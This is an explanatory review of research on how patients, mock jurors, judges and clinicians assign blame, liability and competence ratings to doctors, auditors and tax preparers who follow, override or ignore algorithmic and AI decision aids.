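# How Observers Assign Blame and Liability to Professionals Who Follow or Override Algorithmic Advice

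## How observers judge a professional who used a decision aid

A decision aid is a scoring rule, computer program or AI system that gives a professional a prediction or recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. Doctors use decision aids when reading scans or choosing drug doses, and some judges use them when deciding whether to release a defendant. If the decision turns out badly, other people have to judge how much the professional is to blame. Researchers in psychology, law, medicine and accounting have studied these judgments since the 1990s, mostly by inventing cases and varying whether the professional followed the aid's advice or overrode it.

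*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* asked ordinary adults, acting as mock jurors, to give a verdict on an invented lawsuit. In the case, an AI system correctly flags a patient's CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist looks at the scan and finds no evidence of bleeding in the brain. The patient therefore receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous when the brain is bleeding. The patient suffers irreversible brain damage and sues the radiologist.

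Both views are understandable. The radiologist received a correct warning. But the decision is left to a radiologist so that someone can disagree with the software, and anyone who does will sometimes disagree when it is right.

Several kinds of observer judge professionals who use decision aids. Patients decide whether to trust a doctor again or recommend the doctor to a friend, and jurors reach a verdict. In some legal systems, a court-appointed medical expert advises the judge on whether the treatment was acceptable. Voters judge public officials, including elected judges in many American states.

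Researchers measure different things depending on the observer. Some ask for a rating of blame or fault, some for a fitting punishment, and some for a verdict; the mock jurors in the brain bleed case decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The same person may answer these questions differently, for example by thinking that a doctor reasoned well but still wanting the doctor punished because the patient's injury is so grave. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, accept that it can make sense to punish people more severely for worse consequences, because observers seldom know what the person knew at the time and the severity of the harm is a clue to how careless the person was. They do not apply this reasoning to ratings of how well someone decided when the observer already has all the information that the decision-maker had.

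### Negligence and the standard of care

The legal question in a malpractice suit is narrower than blame. A professional is negligent when their conduct falls below the standard of care and so causes harm. That standard is the level of care the law requires, judged by what reasonably careful peers would do in the circumstances. A patient who sues has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. American and German law share this outline, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, in which Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) compared observers in the two countries. They told participants that causation was not in dispute, so participants only had to decide whether the doctor had breached the duty of care.

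The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 501. Standard of Care for Health Care Professionals* (2025) is an example of how American judges instruct juries on negligence. A practitioner is negligent if they fail to use the skill, knowledge and care that "other reasonably careful" practitioners would use in the same or similar circumstances. In most cases, jurors must determine that level of skill, knowledge and care from expert testimony alone. A companion instruction, the Council's *Success Not Required* (2003), adds that a practitioner is not necessarily negligent just because the treatment failed or because they made an error that was reasonable under the circumstances.

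Experimenters borrow this language, though not always exactly. Participants in the study by Tacconelli and colleagues rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the doctor's decision was one that "could have been made by other reasonably careful medical practitioners". "Could have" is a more forgiving test than "would", because a participant can accept that some careful doctor might have made a choice and still believe that most would have chosen differently.

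Courts have traditionally judged medical negligence by custom, meaning what doctors usually do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a group of lawyers, judges and scholars that publishes influential summaries of American law, revised its account of medical negligence. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) describes the revision as a move away from custom and towards reasonable care, under which juries can sometimes find that a customary practice was itself not good enough. Many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now. Neither standard is easy to apply to a new decision aid, because while few doctors use a tool there is little custom about when to follow it, and a jury has to rely on its own sense of what a careful doctor would do.

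### Lay juries and court-appointed experts

Countries differ in whose sense of reasonableness counts. *The Role of Expert Witnesses in German and U.S. Civil Litigation* (Timmerbeil, 2003) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical patient who develops headaches and limb pain after an appendectomy. Two scientific methods for deciding whether the operation caused the symptoms give opposite answers. In an American court, the patient's lawyer hires an expert who uses the first method, the hospital will probably hire one who uses the second, and the jury decides which expert is more convincing. American judges may appoint a neutral expert but rarely do. In a survey of federal judges that Timmerbeil cites, 81% had never appointed one.

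In Germany the judge controls the proceedings, examines the witnesses and always makes the decision. The court appoints the expert. If a party submits an expert opinion, the court treats it as part of that party's pleadings, not as expert evidence, according to Chambers' *Litigation 2026*, a guide for practitioners. The judge may depart from the appointed expert's view, but the European e-Justice Portal's *Find an expert* describes that view as often crucial to the judgment. Something similar seems to happen in the United States when a court appoints an expert, which is rare. Timmerbeil reports a count by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, in which the decision agreed with the court's expert in 56 of 58 cases.

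So a sample of ordinary adults is a sensible substitute for the people who decide an American malpractice trial, but a sample of doctors better represents those who matter most in a German one. Most American malpractice suits settle before a jury hears them. Jurors' opinions still matter in those cases because both sides consider what a jury would probably have done when they negotiate (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*).

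### Vignette experiments

Real verdicts would be better evidence, but few exist. The researchers behind the brain bleed case explain in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that most malpractice cases settle out of court and off the public record, and those that reach court take years. They and most others in this field therefore run vignette experiments. The researcher writes versions of a short story that differ in one or more details, randomly assigns each participant to read one, and asks for a judgment. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups' average answers that is too large to be luck must come from the changed details.

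Vignette studies leave out much of a trial. Participants usually read a page or so, alone, and answer within minutes. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that real jurors would hear experts for and against taking the AI's advice, which their own participants did not. This omission matters because California tells jurors to determine the standard of care only from expert testimony. Responses to a vignette are closer to the intuitions jurors bring into the courtroom than to their verdicts. The difference in responses between two versions of a story is therefore more reliable than the level in either. If 60% of participants find against a doctor, that figure is not a reliable estimate of how many real juries would.

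### Outcome bias

Nearly all of these stories end in harm, since people sue for malpractice only after an injury. People tend to judge a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even though the decision-maker had the same information either way. This tendency is called outcome bias.

In Baron and Hershey's classic first experiment, twenty undergraduates rated a series of medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite choice would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one story, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that forces him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students knew the risk was 8% in both versions of the story, but they gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05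 when the man died.

Each student rated both versions, with other cases in between, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart story with 692 people who each saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. Only 44 participants said outcomes should not count when evaluating the decision, and even they rated it higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96).

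Hindsight bias is a related error in which people who know how something turned out think it was more likely all along. Baron and Hershey ruled it out by stating the odds. In a radiology case nobody can state the odds so precisely, and both errors may operate together. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. The problem also occurs outside medicine. Lowe and Reckers (2006), in *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors’ evaluations*, review experiments on lawsuits against auditors and describe the effect of outcomes there as robust.

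Observers can sometimes reasonably use an outcome to judge a decision. Baron and Hershey note that an observer who does not know what the decision-maker knew can learn something about it from the result. A missed bleed, for example, is some evidence that the radiologist looked carelessly, though weaker evidence than most people take it to be.

### The override penalty and the shielding effect

If every version of a story ends in the same injury, the injury cannot by itself explain why one version draws more blame than another. Two quantities then become measurable. The override penalty is the extra blame for a bad outcome after overriding an aid, compared with the same outcome when no aid was used. The shielding effect is the reduction in blame for a bad outcome after following an aid, again compared with the same outcome when no aid was used. Writing B for the average blame in each version:

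- override penalty = B(override) − B(no aid)
- shielding effect = B(no aid) − B(follow)

The override penalty and shielding add up to B(override) − B(follow). An experiment in which every professional has an aid can measure only this sum. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of mock jurors find against a doctor who overrode an aid and 50% against a doctor who followed one. If 50% would also find against a doctor who had no aid, the whole difference is an override penalty, and the aid adds legal risk without giving any protection. If the no-aid figure is 70%, the whole difference is shielding, and the aid adds no legal risk even when the doctor overrides it. The same 20-point difference would give a cautious doctor a reason to avoid the aid in the first case and to want it in the second.

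Tobia and colleagues gave all of their fictional physicians AI advice, and they state that their study provides no evidence about the liability of physicians who had none. They use the phrase "shielding effect" for the difference between accepting and rejecting advice, which is the sum above. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that included a version without AI. The study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, refers to an "AI penalty" for the radiologist who misses what the AI detected.

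### What a bad outcome reveals about the aid

A version with no aid does not solve every problem of interpretation. Suppose a professional has only two options, such as reporting a bleed or reporting none, and the correct one leads to a good outcome. The aid can be right or wrong, and the professional can follow or override it.

| | Professional follows the aid | Professional overrides the aid |
|---|---|---|
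| **Aid is right** | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
| **Aid is wrong** | Bad outcome | Good outcome |

A professional can follow or override an aid that is either right or wrong, but only two of these four combinations produce a bad outcome, namely following a wrong aid or overriding a right one. An experiment that compares following with overriding after a bad outcome therefore also varies whether the aid was right, and random assignment cannot separate the two effects.

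Observers may blame a professional more for overriding an aid because they dislike disobedience to the machine. They may also blame the professional for neglecting a correct warning, which is a more defensible reason, since a careful radiologist who receives a warning might be expected to look again. How carefully the radiologist should look depends on how often the aid raises false alarms. Ignoring a single alarm is hardly reckless if ninety in a hundred are false. Observers who already know that the alarm was correct may well trust the aid more than the radiologist had reason to beforehand.

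The comparison with no aid is ambiguous in the same way. A radiologist who misses a bleed without AI had no warning to neglect, so jurors may penalize an override because the radiologist had good evidence of the bleed, and not for the override itself. Shielding is ambiguous too. When the AI also finds nothing, jurors may conclude that the bleed was hard to see. They could excuse the radiologist for that reason, without giving any credit for agreeing with the AI.

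Tobia and colleagues note this pattern in their own results on chemotherapy doses. The physicians whom participants rated as most reasonable had accepted advice that was wrong for the patient, while the others had rejected correct advice. In a treatment case, a bad outcome is weaker evidence of whether the advice was correct than it is in a diagnosis, because a patient who did badly on one dose might have done badly on the other as well. People reading a short scenario probably still judge the advice by the outcome.

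*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine receiving the results of a lung scan. Participants were never told whether they had cancer, so the outcome could not affect their judgments. They thought less of a radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI did, but not of one who recommended more. Both radiologists had overridden the AI, so a general dislike of overriding it cannot explain the difference.

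## Ratings of doctors by patients, students and medical trainees

The scenario in the lung scan study by Madanay and colleagues ended before anyone learned whether the patient had cancer. Almost twenty years earlier, *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo and Pezzo, 2006) examined how people rate doctors once a diagnosis has turned out right or wrong. Both of its experiments included a doctor with no decision aid, so the results are directly relevant to the override penalty and the shielding effect.

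In the first experiment, 59 undergraduates read about a doctor who made a correct or an incorrect diagnosis, with or without a computerized aid. All of them rated the quality of the decision and how likely they would be to recommend the doctor. Those who read about an incorrect diagnosis also rated how negligent the doctor was and how likely they would be to sue. When the doctor had used the aid, students were less impressed by a correct diagnosis and less critical of an incorrect one.

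Perhaps the students divided responsibility for the result between the doctor and the computer, which would give the doctor less credit for a success and less blame for a mistake. But the experiment was very small. If the students were spread evenly, about 15 read each version, and only about 30 answered the questions on negligence and suing.

The second experiment was larger, with 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates, and every version of the story ended badly. The doctor did one of four things:

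- agreed with the aid
- heeded the aid against their own opinion
- defied the aid in favor of their own opinion
- used no aid

Participants found the doctor less at fault for agreeing with the aid or heeding it than for using none. They found a doctor who defied the aid and was wrong about as much at fault as one who had no aid. Pezzo and Pezzo therefore found that an aid can reduce a doctor's blame, but they found no clear penalty for overriding it.

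Observers were more lenient towards a doctor who gave up a different opinion to heed wrong advice than towards one who got the diagnosis wrong alone. This is surprising because, if there were only two possible diagnoses, the abandoned opinion was correct, and observers might have been expected to blame this doctor most.

By the same logic, the doctor who defied the aid had ignored correct advice, but participants did not clearly blame this doctor more than one who had received no advice. This is weak evidence against a penalty for overriding the aid, because the experiment had only about 80 people per version, drawn from two quite different groups, and could easily have missed a modest effect.

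 With about 80 people per version, drawn from two quite different groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

The medical students judged the doctor less harshly than the undergraduates did, but accurately predicted the undergraduates' answers. If practicing doctors are similarly lenient, a medical expert in a German court may judge a colleague less harshly than an American jury would.

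### The competence cost of using an aid

Patients also judge doctors who have done nothing wrong. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, asked students to imagine visiting a doctor with a possible ankle fracture or, in a second experiment, a possible blood clot in a deep vein. The doctor used no aid, an unspecified computer aid, or an aid from a prestigious medical center. The students then rated the visit on five criteria, of which the researchers considered the doctor's diagnostic ability the most important. A third experiment repeated the comparison with 74 patients in a clinic waiting room.

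In every experiment, participants rated the doctor who used no aid highest for diagnostic ability. O'Reilly (2013), in *Patient respect drops when doctors diagnose with computer*, a news report for physicians, reports that earlier research found a drop of about 10% in perceived ability when doctors used an aid.

In a fourth experiment, 131 third- and fourth-year medical students read about a doctor who used no aid, followed one, or defied one by treating the patient more or less aggressively than it recommended. They too rated the doctor who used no aid most highly, so medical training did not remove the effect. Even a doctor who consulted the aid and then relied on their own judgment was rated lower than one who never consulted it.

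Doctors who use computer aids may get lower ratings because asking for any kind of help makes them look unsure. Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013), in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, tested this with 434 students, who read about a doctor who made the diagnosis alone, used a computer aid, or consulted a human expert. The students rated the doctor who used the computer aid below the unaided doctor, but they did not give lower ratings to the doctor who consulted an expert. Needing advice therefore cannot fully explain the lower ratings. Patients may think that a colleague considers their particular case while a program applies a general rule, or they may expect good doctors to talk to each other.

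### Why lower competence does not mean more blame

An aid can make a doctor look less able and also less blameworthy because the two ratings measure different things. A competence rating covers the doctor's general ability, including how well they would do with the next patient, while blame concerns one decision and the harm that followed. Before anything has gone wrong, a patient may wonder why the doctor needed a computer. After an injury, the same patient may see the computer as an extra precaution, and may reason that the diagnosis was hard if the computer got it wrong too.

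Negligence law also distinguishes how good a doctor is overall from whether the doctor met the standard of care in a particular case.

However, the ratings depend on more than the wording of the question. In the first experiment by Pezzo and Pezzo, undergraduates answered the same question about the quality of the decision after good and bad outcomes, but the effect of the aid reversed.

Using a decision aid can make a doctor seem less competent whenever a patient notices it, while its protection from blame is useful only after something has gone wrong. A doctor who worries mainly about reputation therefore has a reason to avoid the aid, but one who worries mainly about lawsuits has a reason to use it and follow its advice.

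### Aids that the doctor did not consult

A doctor can also leave an available aid unused. Observers might consider this careless, especially if the aid is accurate and quick to consult. *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid* (Pezzo, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that tested whether they do.

In the first experiment, participants read about a diagnosis by either a physician or an auto mechanic. The researchers included the mechanic to control for perceived expertise. Half of the participants learned that a computerized aid had been available but that nobody had consulted it, while the other half read nothing about an aid. Learning about the unused aid had no significant effect on ratings of the physician's competence, whether the diagnosis turned out well or badly. It raised the mechanic's ratings after a bad outcome, which is hard to explain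 and may be a chance result.

The second experiment made the physician's choice harder to defend. The stories always ended badly, and participants learned that the aid was more accurate than the physician. Some read that the physician did not trust the aid, and others that the physician believed they already knew what its output would be. Participants rated neither physician lower than one in a story that mentioned no aid. But they rated the physician who distrusted the aid lower than the one who claimed to know its output.

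Pezzo and colleagues call the high ratings for the second reason surprising. Participants may have believed that the aid would have given the same wrong answer, in which case consulting it would not have helped the patient. A doctor who distrusted the aid does not have this excuse, because a more accurate aid might have prevented the mistake.

The experiment also included physicians who consulted the aid. Participants gave high ratings to a physician who followed its advice and low ratings to one who ignored it, much as in the 2006 study. These ratings give physicians an incentive not to consult the aid. A physician who consults it, disagrees and turns out to be wrong gets a low rating, while one who never consults it and claims to have known the answer gets a high one, even though the first physician had more information and considered it.

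### Fellow clinicians' ratings of doctors who use generative AI

The aids in the early experiments answered narrow questions, such as whether an ankle was broken. Generative AI, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can discuss a whole case in ordinary language and could do much more of a doctor's reasoning. Using it might lower ratings of a doctor's competence more than the earlier aids did, because it leaves less for the doctor to do. The drop in ratings might also shrink as such systems become a normal part of medical work.

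In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) surveyed 276 practicing clinicians at Johns Hopkins, most of them physicians. The clinicians read about a doctor who assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug to lower blood sugar. Depending on the version, the doctor used no AI, used generative AI as the main tool for the decision, or used it only to verify the decision. The recommendation was the same in every version, and nothing went wrong.

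| Average rating | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Competence (1–7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Clinical skill (1–7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Healthcare experience (1–5 stars) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Using AI as the main tool lowered the competence rating by more than two points on a seven-point scale, and using it as a check lowered it by about one point. The skill score combined ratings of the doctor's clinical management and of how appropriate the new drug was. Since the drug never changed, the clinicians probably thought less of the prescription itself when AI had helped to produce it.

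The participants thought AI was somewhat helpful but still thought less of a colleague who used it. On average, they rated its value for making an assessment accurate at 4.30 out of 7, and they gave 4.96 to a version customized for Johns Hopkins.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers advertised the survey on a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, and those who answered may have had unusually strong opinions about AI. The survey took place in August and September 2024, and Yang and colleagues expect attitudes to change as AI becomes more common in medicine.

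### Patients' ratings of doctors who use AI

The public's reaction seems to be milder. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. Some mentioned that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, and others did not mention AI. The average competence rating was 3.85 out of 5 when AI was not mentioned, 3.71 when it was used for administration, 3.66 for diagnosis and 3.58 for treatment. Participants also found the doctors who used AI less trustworthy and empathic, and were less willing to make an appointment with them.

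The result for administrative AI suggests that the lower competence ratings are not purely judgments about medical skill, because using AI for paperwork is not evidence of how well a doctor diagnoses illness. Some people may dislike AI at the doctor's office, or suspect that a doctor who advertises it will spend less time with them.

Other experiments suggest that ratings depend on what the AI does. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, 2026) reports two German experiments in which participants imagined four visits to an eye doctor. In the first, with 489 people, the doctor either worked without AI, used AI that highlighted features in images of the retina, or used AI that also suggested a diagnosis. Highlighting did not significantly change how trustworthy the doctor seemed (an average of 5.40 out of 7, against 5.33 without AI). When the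 AI also suggested a diagnosis, the average fell to 4.93.

Many participants wrote that they worried about doctors relying too heavily on the AI, and some wanted the doctor to reach a diagnosis before seeing its suggestion. The second experiment, with 570 people, tested that arrangement. The doctor's trustworthiness rating averaged 5.28 without AI and 4.86 when the doctor considered the images and the AI's diagnosis together. The drop disappeared when the doctor assessed the images first, with an average rating of 5.36.

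Madanay and colleagues also found that using AI did not lower a radiologist's rating when the two agreed. Participants rated that radiologist 7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.45 for one who worked without AI. Participants saw separate findings from the AI and the radiologist, which may have made the AI look like a second opinion rather than a substitute for the radiologist's own work.

Clinicians in the Johns Hopkins study still thought less of a doctor who used AI for a second opinion, and the reason is less clear. Clinicians may hold each other to a stricter standard than patients do. They may also have trusted generative AI less than software built to read medical images. No study here gave clinicians and patients the same scenario, so either explanation could be right.

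In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,185 American adults in the summer of 2024 about six medical situations, including possible lung cancer and depression. The recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator, or a doctor with AI. A risk calculator is an older, simple tool that turns facts such as age and smoking status into a probability of disease.

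Participants trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. The odds that they agreed rather than disagreed that they trusted the recommendation were 35% higher for the doctor alone, and 41% lower for the doctor with AI, than for the doctor with a calculator. But participants most often chose the doctor with a calculator as their preferred approach.

The survey's wording may have contributed to the low trust in AI. Before answering, participants read that a risk calculator's predictions are easy to explain because they come from simple math, whereas the rules behind an AI's predictions cannot always be explained. That description fits many systems, but it gave participants a reason to prefer the calculator.

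Studies of AI therefore still find that doctors can be rated as less competent for using it, though this does not happen every time. Among patients, the effect is clearest when the AI may have replaced some of the doctor's own thinking. The evidence on generative AI is more limited, since only the Johns Hopkins study specified that kind of system.

### From short stories to real patients

Much of the early evidence came from undergraduates, most of whom have probably had little experience of serious illness. This is less of a problem for the finding that doctors who use algorithmic advice are rated as less competent, because clinic patients, medical students and practicing clinicians also rated them lower. The early evidence on blame is weaker because Pezzo and Pezzo tested only undergraduates and medical students, none of whom suffered the consequences of the doctor's mistake.

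Short texts may also exaggerate the effect of an aid because participants have little else by which to judge the doctor. A real patient can see whether the doctor listens and explains things clearly. O'Reilly reports a similar caution from Victoria Shaffer, who worked on both the 2007 and 2013 studies.

Porat, Delaney and Kostopoulou (2017), in *The impact of a diagnostic decision support system on the consultation*, studied consultations that were closer to ordinary visits. General practitioners saw standardized patients (people trained to play a patient), first without a diagnostic aid and then with one built into the electronic health record. The patients were about equally satisfied either way. This is some evidence that using an aid lowers a doctor's perceived competence less when patients meet the doctor, although satisfaction is not the same as perceived ability, and people playing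 a role have no illness to worry about.

Attitudes toward a doctor may also have little effect on what patients do. In Schaffernak's first experiment, AI that suggested a diagnosis made the doctor seem less trustworthy but did not significantly change participants' willingness to follow the doctor's advice. The stories all involved a worrying result that needed action, so participants may have wanted to follow the advice as a precaution, whatever they thought of the doctor.

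The findings on blame may not apply to today's AI. Observers might blame a doctor much more for ignoring a system that usually outperforms specialists than for ignoring a simple program with a mediocre record. A more accurate system could also better shield doctors who follow it from blame, because following it would seem more reasonable. In addition, no doctor lost money or a job because of a participant's rating, as can happen after a verdict. Arkes and colleagues later came closer to courtroom conditions by showing mock jurors a filmed malpractice trial.

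## Mock jurors and judges in lawsuits against doctors, auditors and tax preparers

Many doctors fear that using a decision aid will count against them in court. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, tested this fear by sending a DVD of a staged malpractice trial to a national sample of adults eligible for jury service and asking them for a verdict. The same researchers had earlier asked students and patients how capable a doctor seemed.

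### A filmed appendicitis trial

The doctor on trial had to decide whether to operate on a patient with possible appendicitis. The decision aid was the Alvarado score, which adds up points for symptoms and test results. Some jurors saw a case in which the patient's symptoms would score 7, which makes appendicitis probable, while others saw one in which the symptoms would score 4, which is not compatible with the diagnosis.

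| Patient's score | Doctor operates | Doctor does not operate |
|---|---|---|
| **7** | Fits the symptoms | Goes against the symptoms |
| **4** | Goes against the symptoms | Fits the symptoms |

Each of these four cases had two versions, one in which the doctor used the score and one in which the doctor did not. The patient suffered the same harm in all eight versions.

A doctor who never calculated the score could still make the decision it would have recommended, or the opposite one. The researchers could therefore compare two doctors who saw the same symptoms, made the same decision and had the same bad result, but differed in whether they had used the aid. This tests the override penalty more fairly than a story about a missed bleed, where the radiologist without AI has no warning to ignore, because here the unaided doctor saw the same warning signs as the aided one.

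Jurors said whether the doctor had met the standard of care. Those who said no also rated, on a ten-point scale, how much punishment the doctor deserved. Of the 1,000 people who received the DVD, 655 returned usable answers, or about 80 per version.

In the 2008 paper, Arkes and colleagues report that using the aid did not affect the verdict. Jurors were more likely to side with a doctor whose decision suited the patient's symptoms, which meant operating when there were many and not operating when there were few.

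In a conference abstract two years earlier, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006) had reported a different result. Jurors were more likely to find against a doctor who used the aid, saw a high score and ignored the recommendation to operate. The effect of ignoring the symptoms on the verdict depended on both whether the doctor had used the aid and how high the score was, a significant three-way interaction (p < .01).

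The 2006 abstract concludes that doctors who ignore a recommendation to act are more vulnerable to losing the case, while the 2008 paper says doctors' fears about using aids are misplaced. The 2008 abstract does not mention the earlier result or explain why the conclusion changed. The verdict data are therefore poor evidence for or against an override penalty.

The study's small size is another reason for caution. If jurors were divided evenly among the versions, comparing any two versions gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Comparing all doctors who used the aid with all who did not reduces the margin to about 7 points, but it mixes doctors who followed the score with doctors who went against it. The study could therefore find no influence even if there were an effect large enough to concern a hospital's lawyers.

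The two accounts agree about punishment. In 2006, Arkes and colleagues reported that 249 jurors, or 38%, thought the doctor had fallen below the standard of care. These jurors, they reported, were especially harsh towards doctors who had used the aid and rejected its advice. In 2008 they described the same pattern more positively, as "a measure of protection" for doctors who complied.

This comparison is weaker than the one on verdicts, because only jurors who had already found against the doctor gave a punishment rating. Random assignment makes the eight groups of jurors alike at the start, but the jurors who found against the doctor may still differ from group to group. The rating also has no exact equivalent in court, where a malpractice jury normally awards money to compensate the patient. The jury's anger at the doctor is not supposed to change the amount, though it might.

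Undergraduates and medical students in Pezzo and Pezzo's experiment had judged a doctor less at fault for following an aid than for using none. Arkes and colleagues found that following an aid gave the doctor no such protection in jurors' verdicts. Jurors may have learned little from the Alvarado score that they could not see for themselves. The score summarizes symptoms, and a juror who hears that the patient had most of the signs of appendicitis can conclude without it that the doctor should have operated.

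### A firm's own aid as evidence of careful work

Accounting researchers had been asking similar questions since the early 1990s. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free of serious errors. If the auditor misses an error or a fraud, investors who relied on the accounts may lose money and sue. The legal test resembles the one for doctors. *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion*, a juror study published in 2022, describes the test as whether the auditor used the reasoning and judgment that any other careful and competent auditor would apply in similar circumstances.

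Few jurors know what a competent auditor does. The doctoral thesis *Juror decision-making in professional liability cases* argues that professional standards are so open to interpretation that knowing the outcome can change the standard jurors apply. Jurors who know that a company collapsed may decide that careful auditors would have done more checks, and then fault the auditor for not doing them.

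A decision aid provides a firmer standard for judging an auditor's work. If the auditor's firm has written down which figures to examine and what to conclude from them, a plaintiff can present that document as the firm's view of careful work.

Some accounting firms adopted decision aids so that their staff would keep to a standard the firm could defend in court, according to Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993) in *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes*. They studied 82 American judges from courts of general jurisdiction, which hear most kinds of case, and found that the judges relied on the firm's internal guidance when they evaluated the injured party's claims. Jennings and colleagues warned that a firm that sets its own standard may face serious legal consequences when its auditors do not keep to it.

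In *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1995) again recruited American judges, who assessed an auditor after an alleged audit failure. Analytical procedures are checks for figures that look wrong given everything else the auditor knows, such as a profit margin that jumps when nothing about the business has changed. The researchers expected judges to hold an auditor who fully used a decision aid less liable than one who had no aid, and an auditor who used it incompletely more liable.

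As predicted, judges held auditors more liable for using the aid incompletely. Contrary to the other prediction, they did not hold auditors less liable for using it fully when it had failed to find the error.

This lopsided result makes sense if judges treat the aid as a minimum. An auditor who completes every step has only done what the firm expected, while one who skips steps has done less than the firm itself thought necessary. On this view, adopting an aid exposes auditors to blame for skipping steps but doesn't give them a new defense when they complete them all.

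The 1995 experiment supports the idea that a firm's aid becomes evidence of what careful auditors do. It is weaker evidence of how judges would treat an auditor who disagrees with the aid for a reason, because it tested incomplete use rather than overriding. An auditor who leaves part of an aid unused may have been in a hurry, so judges might reasonably be harder on that auditor than on one who considered the aid's recommendation and rejected it.

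The firm's rule also doesn't necessarily establish the standard of care, because a firm can ask more of its staff than the law does. If a firm requires ten checks where most competent auditors make six, an auditor who makes eight has broken the firm's rule but has still been more careful than most. A judge who treats the rule as the legal minimum penalizes the firm for setting a higher standard.

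An auditor who follows officially approved practice may still have to persuade a jury that the practice was careful. *Does Susceptibility to the Numerosity Heuristic Impact Juror Assessments of Auditors' Liability?* (2021) concerns guidance that lets auditors rely on work by a client's internal audit staff if those staff are competent and objective. Relying on that work can still increase an auditor's litigation risk, and features such as the client's number of locations can raise it further.

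### Reliable and unreliable aids

Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) tested whether the quality of the aid matters, which neither of the experiments with judges shows. They gave actual jurors a hypothetical lawsuit over a failed audit. The auditor had followed an aid, overridden it or used none, and the aid was either highly reliable or not.

When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held the auditor more responsible for overriding it than for using no aid (an override penalty). They held the auditor less responsible for following it, even though its recommendation turned out to be wrong (a shielding effect). When the aid was unreliable, using it made almost no difference to the auditor's liability.

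These results help explain why observers penalize an override. They suggest that jurors treat the aid's recommendation as evidence and ask whether the auditor had a good reason to discount it. If jurors simply disliked people who disobey a machine, they should also have penalized the auditor for overriding a poor aid. The same is true if they were enforcing the firm's rules for their own sake, since a rule based on a poor aid is still the firm's rule.

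This result fits a modified version of the idea that an aid shows what careful professionals do. A careful auditor would not put much trust in a tool that is often wrong, so such a tool is poor evidence of what careful auditors do. Jurors may reason this way without separating what the auditor knew from what other auditors would have done.

Reliability also seems to matter in radiology. Michael Bernstein and colleagues found that telling mock jurors an AI system's error rates reduced the radiologist's perceived liability.

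The jurors' leniency toward auditors who followed a reliable aid is harder to reconcile with the 1995 experiment, in which judges gave no credit for using an aid fully. Judges may be less forgiving than jurors, perhaps because they have seen many defendants point to a completed checklist. But the two experiments also used different aids and cases, and only a study that gave judges and jurors the same case could show whether the type of observer explains the different results.

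In *Effects of Decision-Aid Use on Evaluations of Tax Preparer Liability*, Rufus had 226 qualified jurors read about a client who sued a tax preparer for negligence. As with auditors, jurors held the preparer less liable for following a decision aid and more liable for overriding it, but this time the aid's reliability did not affect their judgments.

Jurors should have given an unreliable tax aid less weight if they cared only about the quality of the evidence. Perhaps they think of tax as a matter of rules with correct answers, which a computer ought to get right, and so discount what they read about the aid's reliability. Auditing involves more estimates and suspicion, so jurors may find it easier to believe a warning that an audit aid is often wrong. The description of the unreliable aid may also have been more striking in one of the experiments.

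Rufus also found that jurors were more likely to award damages against a large firm, while the size of the firm's fee made no significant difference. A firm's size doesn't affect whether its employee should have trusted the aid, so jurors' decisions depend on more than the aid.

### Auditors who use AI

Auditors once tested a sample of a client's transactions and drew inferences about the rest. Besides recommending conclusions, AI can now examine every transaction and flag those that break a rule, such as a sale without the required approval. A large company can have far more of these flagged transactions, called exceptions, than its auditors have time to investigate.

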